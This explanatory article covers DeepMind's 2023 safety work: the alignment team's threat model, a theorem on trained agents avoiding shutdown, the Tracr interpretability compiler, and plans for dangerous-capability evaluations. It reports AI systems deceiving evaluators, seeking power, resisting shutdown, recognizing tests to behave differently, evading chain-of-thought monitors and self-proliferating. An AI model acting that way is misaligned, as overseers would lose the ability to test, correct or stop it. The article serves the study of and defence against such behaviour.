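# DeepMind's safety work before the Google Brain merger, January to April 2023

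## DeepMind's safety teams and their strategy in early 2023

DeepMind was an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis co-founded it in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in January 2023 it was a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks, and several of its teams worked on the dangers of developing it. Alphabet had a second large AI laboratory, Google Brain, which was part of Google Research and based in the United States. According to The Next Web, the two laboratories had developed a rivalry.

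On January 12, 2023, DeepMind researchers released Tracr, a tool for testing methods of interpreting neural networks. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda joined the laboratory within the same few months. On February 28, DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar posted a mathematical argument about AI systems that seek power. On March 7, Krakovna and Rohin Shah, who led the alignment team, posted an outline of that team's strategy. On April 20, Google DeepMind (2023) announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain. "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, appeared after the merger, on May 24, but grew out of work already under way in March.

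### The outline of March 7

The March outline was a set of slides on how the team hoped to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. The slides came from a talk that Krakovna had given at a seminar of SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. The post was originally titled "DeepMind alignment team's strategy", and some readers took it for everything the team had to say on the subject. Krakovna and Shah changed the title and explained that they had wanted "partial communication rather than no communication". They also added a disclaimer that the slides were unfinished and gave the team's own views, which DeepMind had not officially endorsed. The outline is therefore good evidence of what the safety researchers believed, but not of what the company had agreed to do.

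The slides begin with the team's forecast that AGI would come from scaled-up foundation models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Foundation models are very large networks trained on broad data, which developers then adapt to particular uses. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The team thought AGI probably needed only a few more fundamental innovations. It also thought such systems would plausibly be goal-directed, behaving coherently toward a goal in new situations, and would have situational awareness, such as knowing that they run on a computer and that people are training them.

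### How the team expected things to go wrong

The threat model starts from two technical faults. In specification gaming, a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what was meant. A standard example is an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle and collect bonus points and never finished the race. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that fits its training situations but is wrong in new ones. In the game CoinRun, an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

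From there the scenario has four steps:

1. A mix of both faults, with goal misgeneralization contributing slightly more, gives a model the wrong goal.
2. The model plans toward that goal and seeks power in order to reach it. The team expected this to arise mainly during RLHF, because RLHF tends to make models more goal-directed and because the tasks used at that stage reward planning.
3. Nobody notices. The model shows deceptive alignment, which is a misaligned model behaving well because it is being trained or tested, and the tools for inspecting its reasoning are too weak to expose it.
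4. People with the authority to act may not understand in time, if society has responded inadequately to earlier warning signs.

The team said this scenario was the most likely route to an existential catastrophe if one happened, but that they were uncertain how likely the scenario was in absolute terms.

The outline grouped its remedies under "outer" misalignment (a bad objective) and "inner" misalignment (a bad result from a good objective), and many readers would have sorted the two faults the same way. Shah had warned against relying on these terms two months earlier, in a January 6 post in the team's running collection, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), which Krakovna began under that username. Shah had given more than ten alignment researchers two descriptions of an AI system that writes useful code in training and enslaves programmers after release.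 Most called the first outer misalignment and almost all called the second inner, although the second only added detail to the first. Shah advised using the two terms, if at all, to organize a plan rather than to classify failures, which is why the threat model refers to a mix.

The slides also compared the team's views with those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for arguing that AGI will very probably end in disaster. The team agreed that a model's capabilities may generalize further than its alignment, and that an AI system does not naturally accept correction. It disagreed that cooperation to slow AGI down is impossible, or that safety requires a single drastic act to stop every other developer.

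### Components and enablers

The team illustrated its remedy with a map on which each point is a possible model. Red regions contain highly competent models that cause catastrophe, and blue regions contain highly competent models that do not. In the illustration, training follows a path across the map that ends in red by default. The aim is to find a point where the path turns, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and apply a technique there that sends it toward blue.

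Components are the techniques for building an aligned model. The largest was scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer and a person judges. Other components were process-based feedback, which rates how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself, and red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

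Enablers are ways to detect dangerous models, which makes it easier to get the components right. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithms it has learned, was meant to reveal misaligned reasoning. Cross-examination would look for inconsistencies in a model's statements. Dangerous-capability evaluations would test whether a model can do something that would enable extreme harm, to show when it had crossed a threshold. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm.) The team also wanted to predict sudden jumps in ability during training.

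Three teams shared the work, and the outline noted that other people at DeepMind were doing relevant research too.

| Team | Lead | Main projects in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable Alignment | Geoffrey Irving | Sparrow, process-based feedback, red-teaming |
| Alignment | Rohin Shah | Capability evaluations (Mary Phuong), mechanistic interpretability (Vladimir Mikulik), goal misgeneralization (Shah), causal models of agents (Tom Everitt), outreach inside DeepMind (Krakovna) |
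| Strategy and Governance | Allan Dafoe | Capability evaluations, engagement with institutions |

Scalable Alignment worked mostly on components, and the other two teams mostly on enablers. Shah's team ran many small projects at once, each with a written account of how it would reduce existential risk, while Irving's ran a few large projects on the strongest language models available.

### Sparrow

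Sparrow was the most developed component. It was a chatbot that could search the internet through Google and show the evidence for an answer. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) introduced it as "a research model and proof of concept", and Irving described it similarly to VentureBeat in *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow's training, which was RLHF with two additions. As in ordinary RLHF, raters chose the answers they preferred, and DeepMind used their choices to train a model of how useful an answer is. The first addition was a set of 23 written rules for good conduct, such as making no threats and not claiming to be a person. DeepMind asked raters about each rule separately. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, and DeepMind used those conversations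 to train a second model to spot violations. Reinforcement learning then used both models' scores. The second addition was the evidence, which raters could use to check an answer.

Participants judged 78% of Sparrow's answers to factual questions to be plausible and supported by evidence. They could still trick it into breaking a rule 8% of the time, but they could trick the original dialogue model roughly three times as often. The 78% figure measures plausibility and support rather than truth, because even experts found it difficult to verify correctness. Sparrow made human judgement more precise but did not extend it to questions that people cannot judge, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve.

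Krakovna and Shah compared their team's strategy with OpenAI's. Both labs were building scalable oversight on top of RLHF, so the components of their plans were similar. DeepMind's team was less confident that components would work by default and relied more on enablers, especially interpretability and capability evaluations. OpenAI also planned to have language models do much of the alignment research. This was a smaller part of the DeepMind team's plan, and the team mostly counted on others to produce the tools.

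### Would a trained agent resist shutdown?

The threat model needed an argument for why a model with a wrong goal would seek power. Earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues had shown that most reward functions favour actions that keep options open, but training does not select from all possible reward functions. In work posted in February and published as *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar examined whether these results still hold for trained agents.

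If an agent behaves perfectly in training, many different reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. Krakovna and Kramar call these the training-compatible goal set, and assume that the agent learns one goal drawn at random from it. In CoinRun, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

The agent now faces a situation that never came up in training, where it can shut down or do something else. Shutdown leads to a final state that gives its reward once. Some of the other reachable states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them forever. The agent values a reward one step later at γ times the same reward now, so a recurrent state with reward *r* is worth *V* × *r*, where *V* is the expected number of visits after discounting. If the agent can step straight into such a state and stay, *V* is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

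If shutdown is the best choice under a goal in the set, the final state must have a higher reward than the recurrent state, because shutdown is better even though *V* is above 1. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the larger one many times in the recurrent state but the smaller one only once in the final state, so shutdown is no longer the best choice. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the training record as well as the original and belongs to the same set. With *n* suitable recurrent states there are *n* possible swaps, so each goal under which shutdown is best has *n* counterparts under which it is not. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is half for one recurrent state and about 99% for a hundred. As γ approaches 1, more recurrent states qualify.

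The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list: the agent learns a goal, the goal is drawn at random from the set, the numbers of states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, γ is high, and no training state is reachable from the new situation. The result depends most on the random draw. If training tended to produce goals compatible with shutdown, the counting argument would no longer hold, however many recurrent states there were.

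Turner, whose theorems the paper extends, objected in the comments that trained networks do not learn goals in this way. His counterexample was a network trained to steer a mouse to cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. Most reward functions compatible with that training don't help predict what the mouse does when the cheese moves, whereas Turner had predicted beforehand that it would head for the top right and look for cheese there. Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and that the set of compatible reward functions cannot be used to predict behaviour in general. But she thought it might still predict a tendency to seek power, because power helps with most goals. They were applying two criteria from Shah's other January 6 post, in which he said that any definition of an AI's "objective" should be probable (there is good reason to think real systems will have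 one) and predictive (knowing that a system has one helps to forecast its behaviour). Turner finally accepted that the result was predictive given the assumptions, but denied that the assumptions were probable.

Later assessments are closer to Turner's view. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts the paper among the "power-seeking theorems" and argues that results which need substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the general claim. In the team's own 2024 summary, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan write that the paper shows how the risk argument would apply to a learned agent, but that it "still assumes that the AI system is pursuing a goal". The theorem therefore supports the second step of the threat model only for a model that already has a goal, and does not show how often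 RLHF produces one.

### Objections to the plan

The outline ended with some "general hopes", which drew most of the criticism. One was that during training "the game is skewed in our favour". Asked why, the team said that developers can restart training, choose exactly what data the model sees, and use interpretability to examine and change its beliefs and goals. A reader objected that the model needs to win only once. The reply was that developers also need to succeed only once, if they build an aligned system able to end the period of acute danger, and that a takeover by a single AI was in any case less likely than one by many systems that could succeed only together. This answers the point about winning once, but the advantage from interpretability was still only a hope in 2023, because nobody could yet reliably read or edit a large model's goals.

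Another reader asked what would stop a model in the blue region from drifting into the red. The team expected an aligned model to have an incentive to preserve its goals, though it would need human help to extend them correctly to new situations. This assumes the model's goals are already good and stable enough to be worth preserving, which the components were supposed to ensure.

The sharpest dispute concerned the hope that the techniques would not have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because they would act earlier, while the model was still in a grey area between blue and red. A critic said this tacitly assumed that success in the grey area would be enough. A member of the team, writing in a personal capacity, agreed. The bet was that the more early deception developers catch, the less likely they are ever to reach the red area, but neither side had evidence to settle the question.

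### What the team said later

By 2024 the merged company had regrouped the work into AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, with Shah and Dafoe among the leaders. In a summary of the previous year and a half, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan named three big bets: oversight, interpretability, and checks on whether models could cause catastrophe. They conceded that the bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". All three bets were in the March slides.

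In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the strategy systematically in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. This time the company backed it publicly, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was among those who presented it on the company's website, in Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. The paper covers deliberate misuse by people as well as misalignment. Capability evaluations, previously listed among the enablers, are now central to the defence against misuse. The largest addition is a second line of defence in case alignment fails, in which developers treat the model as an untrusted insider, limit what it can reach, and monitor what it does. The 2023 slides had concentrated on steering training away from such failures. The 2025 approach keeps part of the earlier wager, as it still sets superintelligence aside on the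 assumption that capabilities will not leap far ahead of the investment behind them. Interpretability remains an enabler, but according to the paper it "has not yet enabled" uses such as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned.

By July 2026 the team had shifted its emphasis to models already in use. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the team is "fully in the midgame". It used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because it considered them poor analogies for future risks. It now works with the Gemini teams because it thinks current models resemble the ones that could soon speed up AI research. To detect misaligned reasoning, the team relies heavily on monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. On hard tasks the model needs that text to get the answer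 right, so the text should be informative. If models stop reasoning in readable words, the team expects to fall back on the monitoring and access limits of 2025. Work on debate continues, mostly unpublished. Shah and Farquhar still consider it "very intractable" to build an alignment evaluation that a deceptive model could not fool.

Shah's public account of the odds has also softened, or at least become more exact. In the 2023 picture, training produced a catastrophic model by default. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah said there was "no particularly compelling argument" for expecting that outcome by default, but that the suggestive arguments were enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

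## Tracr and the growth of the interpretability team

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, one of the enablers in the March slides, lacked a reliable way to check their results. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network until it performs well, and nobody knows beforehand which algorithm those numbers will implement. Researchers can therefore test a proposed explanation only by running more experiments on the same network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. Researchers had described them in 2022 after many experiments, and others then found that the description needed changes even for very small models.

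A researcher writes an algorithm as a short program, and Tracr compiles it into the weights of a transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The transformer runs the program. The researcher can then apply an interpretability method to the transformer and compare the resulting explanation with the program. Vladimir Mikulik of DeepMind proposed the idea, and David Lindner of ETH Zurich led the project while working at DeepMind.

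### From a program to a transformer

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately.

Tracr's input language is RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language, which Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable holds one value per position. For the input "hello", `tokens` holds the five letters and `indices` holds the numbers 0 to 4. RASP has two kinds of operation:

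- An elementwise operation changes each value on its own, as when `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. It corresponds to an MLP layer.
- A select-aggregate operation combines values from different positions. `select` tests every pair of positions against a condition and records the results in a grid of ones and zeros. `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions, so a row that selects the values 10 and 20 gives 15. Together they correspond to an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer.

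Tracr turns a program into weights in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph that runs from the tokens and positions to the output, with a node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each node could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are both fixed.
3. It translates each node separately into a block. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, which for categories are simply lookup tables. Select-aggregate operations become attention heads, in which one matrix determines where the head looks and another determines what it copies.
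4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. The method is a rule of thumb, and the model is sometimes larger than necessary.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and stacks the blocks.
6. It converts the result into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

Tracr represents each variable in the residual stream as either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single dimension, which holds the value. Because Tracr assigns these dimensions, the researcher has a label for every one.

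### A worked example

The main example of Lindner and colleagues is `frac_prevs`, which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program has three lines:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each position that contains an x.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions.

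For the input "x a c x", the compiled model works as follows.

| Layer | Operation | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | None | – | – | – | – |
| MLP 1 | Writes `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | Writes `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | None | – | – | – | – |

The design always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. This program needs only an MLP layer followed by an attention layer, so two layers do nothing.

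The second attention layer has to reproduce an exact average with softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into weights adding up to 1. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1 and others a score of 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. After softmax, the selected positions share almost all the weight equally. The program selects four positions at the final x, so each counts for a quarter and the result is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4, or 1/2. A head cannot give zero weight to everything, so Tracr also places a marker with a score of 1/2 at the start of the input. The marker receives the weight only when the program selects nothing.

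### Compressing the models

The `frac_prevs` model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Trained networks seem to use far fewer dimensions for the same number of features. Earlier work on toy models had shown superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Superposition makes networks hard to interpret because one dimension carries traces of several features. Lindner and colleagues wanted to study it in transformers that carry out multi-step algorithms.

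They squeezed the residual stream from *D* dimensions to a smaller number *d* with a matrix *W*, which the model applies every time it reads or writes. They froze all the other weights and trained only *W*, to minimize the average over inputs of

*L*(out) + *L*(layer).

The first term penalizes wrong outputs, using cross-entropy for categories and squared error for numbers. The second is the sum over layers of (*h* − *ĥ*)², where *h* is a layer's output in the original model and *ĥ* is the same layer's output in the compressed one. This second term pushes the compressed model to compute its answer the same way the original does.

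The researchers compressed `frac_prevs` from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. They also examined a version with 8 dimensions. The input dimension for x and the two working variables mostly kept separate dimensions. The dimensions for a, b and c disappeared, since the task does not require telling those letters apart. The position labels overlapped, as the toy models would predict for features that are rarely active and never occur together. The input dimension for x and `is_x` also overlapped partly, apparently because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, failed to preserve the features the task needs.

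The sorting program finds each number's position by counting the smaller numbers, then moves the number there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for the target position. The compiled model stores it as a category, with one dimension per position, but the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number.

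This makes the compiled program less reliable as ground truth for the compressed model. Judged against the compiler's labels, an interpretability tool would be marked wrong for correctly finding a single number in the compressed model, and right for mistakenly finding separate categories. High accuracy would not reveal the mismatch, because both encodings sort correctly. The researchers called this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also a chance to learn which encodings networks tend to use.

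### What a compiled model can test

A compiled model is easy to study, even without compression. It has no layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors in ordinary transformers. Its attention patterns are all-or-nothing, and its programs produce definite answers rather than the probabilities a language model produces. Each feature also lies along its own dimension, so a researcher can often read the computation directly from the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues warn that a tool might rely on this neatness, and that success on a compiled model is "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A good method might also fail the test if it relies on properties that only trained networks have.

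The first version, from January 12, 2023, already contained the compiler and the compression experiments. The version for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is dated November 3 and adds Sebastian Farquhar as an author. It also corrects the January version's claim about RASP that a single attention head could not combine two selection conditions on four separate variables. After a reader found a mistake, the researchers showed that one head can implement "and", although it generally cannot implement "or". Tracr still accepts neither, but a programmer can rewrite a program to avoid them.

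The November version also reports the first outside uses. Conmy and colleagues had used compiled models to test a method that automatically finds circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Friedman and colleagues had built on Tracr to train transformers that researchers can convert into readable programs.

Later results confirmed the warning about a minimum bar. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), a new circuit-finding method received a perfect score on four compiled models, including `frac_prevs` and two sorting programs. But the correct circuit was defined as every attention component that wrote something non-trivial to the residual stream, so the method only had to separate the working parts of a compiled model from parts that do almost nothing.

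The supply of test cases was another limit, because few people write RASP. Thurnherr and Scheurer used language models to write most of the 121 programs in *TracrBench* (2024) and completed the rest by hand.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed the lack of realism. They objected that most weights in a compiled model are zero, and that compression leaves the empty components in place, so they trained new transformers to follow the compiled circuits. During training, they ran each new model on one input but replaced one component's activity with its activity on another input. They made the matching replacement in the compiled model and penalized any difference between the two outputs. They also replaced the activity of components that were supposed to play no part, and penalized any effect on the output. This produced 86 models with known circuits, 85 of them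 from Tracr programs. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding techniques on these models and were able to distinguish good methods from bad ones. Conmy's method clearly beat subnetwork probing applied to whole components (*p* ≈ 0.0004), where the earlier comparison had been unclear. Edge attribution patching, a faster method, did poorly in its basic form but was competitive in a refined one.

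Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used the same models to test AI agents as interpreters in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They gave agents 84 of these circuits and asked what each component did. The best agent chose the right role for 79% of components, and the agent that best described the overall task was right 83% of the time. Descriptions of individual components were weaker, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but failed when designing and running the tests. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, one agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

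Two other papers from 2026 use the link between programs and transformers differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* describes two compiled programs that detect "ab", one with a joint rule and the other by combining separate tests for the two letters. They agree at all 98 positions tested, so only a method that examines their internals can tell them apart. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* works in the opposite direction, extracting programs from trained models. It uses a new dialect of RASP with softmax attention, which removes the all-or-nothing restriction.

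### Nanda's arrival

The agents in the study by Khan and colleagues inspected models with tools built on TransformerLens, a software library that Neel Nanda and Bloom released in 2022. Nanda studied at Cambridge and then worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic, where they and others wrote the induction-heads paper. In an interview released on February 4, 2023 by AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan said Nanda was doing independent research and would join DeepMind's language model interpretability team around the time the interview came out.

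Nanda's best-known independent work was "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability", written with four colleagues. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Nanda's group trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as on a clock. They found that the network had learned to add by rotation. It represents the inputs *a* and *b* as angles *wa* and *wb*, and combines them with trigonometric identities into the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. It does this at several values of *w* at once, so the correct answer stands out. This mechanism developed gradually during training, well before performance on new examples suddenly improved.

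The group had no source program to compare this explanation with, so they used another strong test, which was to replace parts of the trained network with their own idealized versions. Lindner and colleagues report that this could even improve performance. If the explanation had been wrong, the replacements should have damaged the network. Lindner and colleagues suggested adapting Tracr to produce such replacements for larger models.

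On AXRP, Nanda said interpretability would be reasonably useful if it let a large team find misalignment in one system after two years of work, and more useful if it let researchers tell within a day whether a system was deceptive. The most ambitious goal was to build such checks into training. Nanda also worried that interpretability could speed up AI development, and mentioned a new network architecture that induction heads might have inspired.

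In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda recalled joining DeepMind as an individual researcher and not expecting to run the team. The lead stepped down a few months later, and Nanda gradually took over. At least two other researchers on this line of work moved to the company. Lindner listed ETH Zurich as an affiliation in January 2023 and Google DeepMind in November. Arthur Conmy, who was lead author on the circuit-finding method first tested on Tracr, was on Nanda's team by late 2025.

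### The Chinchilla study

The team's first large test came in July 2023, when *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* applied circuit analysis to DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Nanda had said in the AXRP interview that researchers had found induction heads in models of up to about 13 billion parameters. The researchers studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from identifying the text of the right answer to giving the right letter.

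The existing techniques worked on a model this large. They included measuring how much each component contributes to the final answer and replacing a component's activity to see what changes. The researchers used them to find a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that produce the answer. Some heads, which they named "correct letter" heads, seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as second or third. For ordinary questions, the researchers could greatly simplify what these heads read and wrote without reducing performance. But when they replaced the usual letters with random labels, the explanation covered only part of what the heads did, so the study gave an incomplete account of a few components in one narrow task.

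### The turn away from full reverse engineering

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which were meant to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. The team measured progress by how accurately this combination reproduced the original activity and how few features it needed. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for the result to be useful. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much."

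The team learned more when it tried to use the features. It had predicted that a classifier built on them would handle unfamiliar data better, but this mostly proved false. When researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, simpler methods worked better. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about.

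On December 1, 2025, Nanda, Conmy, Kramár and five colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. They were disappointed by their own progress and that of others. Superposition was still unsolved, especially where features spread across several layers, and the errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others may also compensate, which hides what the first one did. Models now also worked through long series of steps and tool calls, which are far more complicated than a single pass through a network.

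Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, because it had become much better at recognizing them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being tested and one about not being tested. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. This method required very little understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The Google DeepMind team now begins with a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

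Like Tracr, the new approach still depends on known answers. The team recommends exercises in which researchers train a hidden goal into a model and a second group tries to discover it. This is a more realistic test than a compiled program because the model is a large trained network. But the researchers know only the goal they put in, not how the network represents or pursues it, so the exercise can confirm a finding about the goal but not an explanation of the mechanism.

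Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One critic replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that major discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another commenter answered that most progress is incremental, and that many people expect incremental work to reduce the risk substantially. The team still regards full reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several. It bases its case for changing course on several years of results, which show that the methods tried so far were slow, not that the goal is impossible.

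In late 2026 researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire challenged one of the team's reasons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Thomas McGrath, one of Tracr's developers, report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that individual MLP neurons in language models are also predictable and easy to describe. If this holds up, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to untangle a network before studying it, but self-repair and long series of tool calls would still pose difficulties.

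Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had turned from trying to fully understand networks to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That weakens the chain-of-thought monitoring that Google DeepMind's team relies on, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

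## Planning tests for dangerous capabilities

The March outline relied on dangerous-capability evaluations as a second main enabler, alongside interpretability. In these evaluations, researchers give a model a task that could contribute to extreme harm, under controlled conditions, and see how far it gets. They do not need to understand how the model works. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) explained why developers needed such tests and what they should do with the results. The paper is a proposal and reports no new measurements.

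The paper's DeepMind authors gave their employer as Google DeepMind, the merged company's name, but the planning had begun months earlier. In the acknowledgements, Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in a virtual discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations, both held in February 2023. Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung organised the workshop. Leung worked at OpenAI, and Adler had co-written an OpenAI post on the misuse of language models in 2022. Mary Phuong's project on capability evaluations was also "in collaboration with other labs", according to *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, the March outline. The writers consulted the web pages in their reference list between March 18 and April 26, so they were still working on the paper when Google announced the merger on April 20.

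Eleven of the 21 authors came from outside the company. Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo were at OpenAI, Jack Clark at Anthropic, and Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team was already testing language models. Others worked at the universities of Cambridge, Oxford, Toronto and Montreal, or at policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Employees of DeepMind's main competitors had co-written the plan, but this did not commit those companies to it.

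### Extreme risk and the two questions

Shevlane and colleagues define extreme risks by the scale of harm, for example tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order. Such disruption could be a war between states, a significant decline in the quality of public discourse, or a widespread loss of power by people and their institutions. The definition is much more precise for deaths and money than for politics, because there is no agreed measure of public discourse.

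The paper covers harm from misuse and from misalignment. It leaves out harm from models that do important jobs badly, which existing accuracy tests can address, and structural risks, which depend mostly on how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces.

A developer has to determine whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it would. On the first question, the paper lists nine capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation.

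Cyber-offence includes finding and exploiting flaws in software, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection. A coding assistant with this capability could also plant subtle bugs to exploit later. A model with situational awareness can tell whether people are testing it and behave differently during the test, although the awareness does no harm by itself. A model capable of self-proliferation can escape the computers it runs on, earn money, rent computing power and operate many other AI systems.

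Developers should use the list to judge whether a model's capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. If so, they should treat the model as highly dangerous. A model able to disable a power grid would count as highly dangerous even if it had never shown any tendency to do so. To deploy it, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment. A model can also count as highly dangerous without having every capability needed to cause the harm. If it cannot pass as a person, for example, its user might hire someone to make the phone calls.

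The rule assumes the worst about alignment because alignment is harder to test. A chatbot's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models in as many settings as possible, including traps that offer an apparent chance to misbehave, and studying their internal workings.

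### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer plans to train a model much larger than its last one. It first tests the previous model and some small experimental ones. All of them solve easy hacking exercises, and their scores rise steadily with size. The developer forecasts that the new model will have moderate hacking ability, records the forecast in a training risk assessment, and goes ahead on condition that staff repeat the tests regularly.

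Suppose that halfway through training, a model starts to find serious flaws in real software, much earlier than forecast. The developer pauses training and can then investigate the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. Any change should remove the ability, not merely lower the test score. Under mature regulation, an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve resuming training.

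The developer changes the data and finishes training. Its staff, who know the model best and have the fullest access, then test the model again. Outside researchers test it through an interface, and an independent auditor judges whether it is safe to release. These results go into a deployment risk assessment, which determines whether to release the model and under what restrictions. The developer might limit the number of users, the tools the model can operate or how long it can act unsupervised. Release starts with a small group of users and expands as evidence of safety accumulates.

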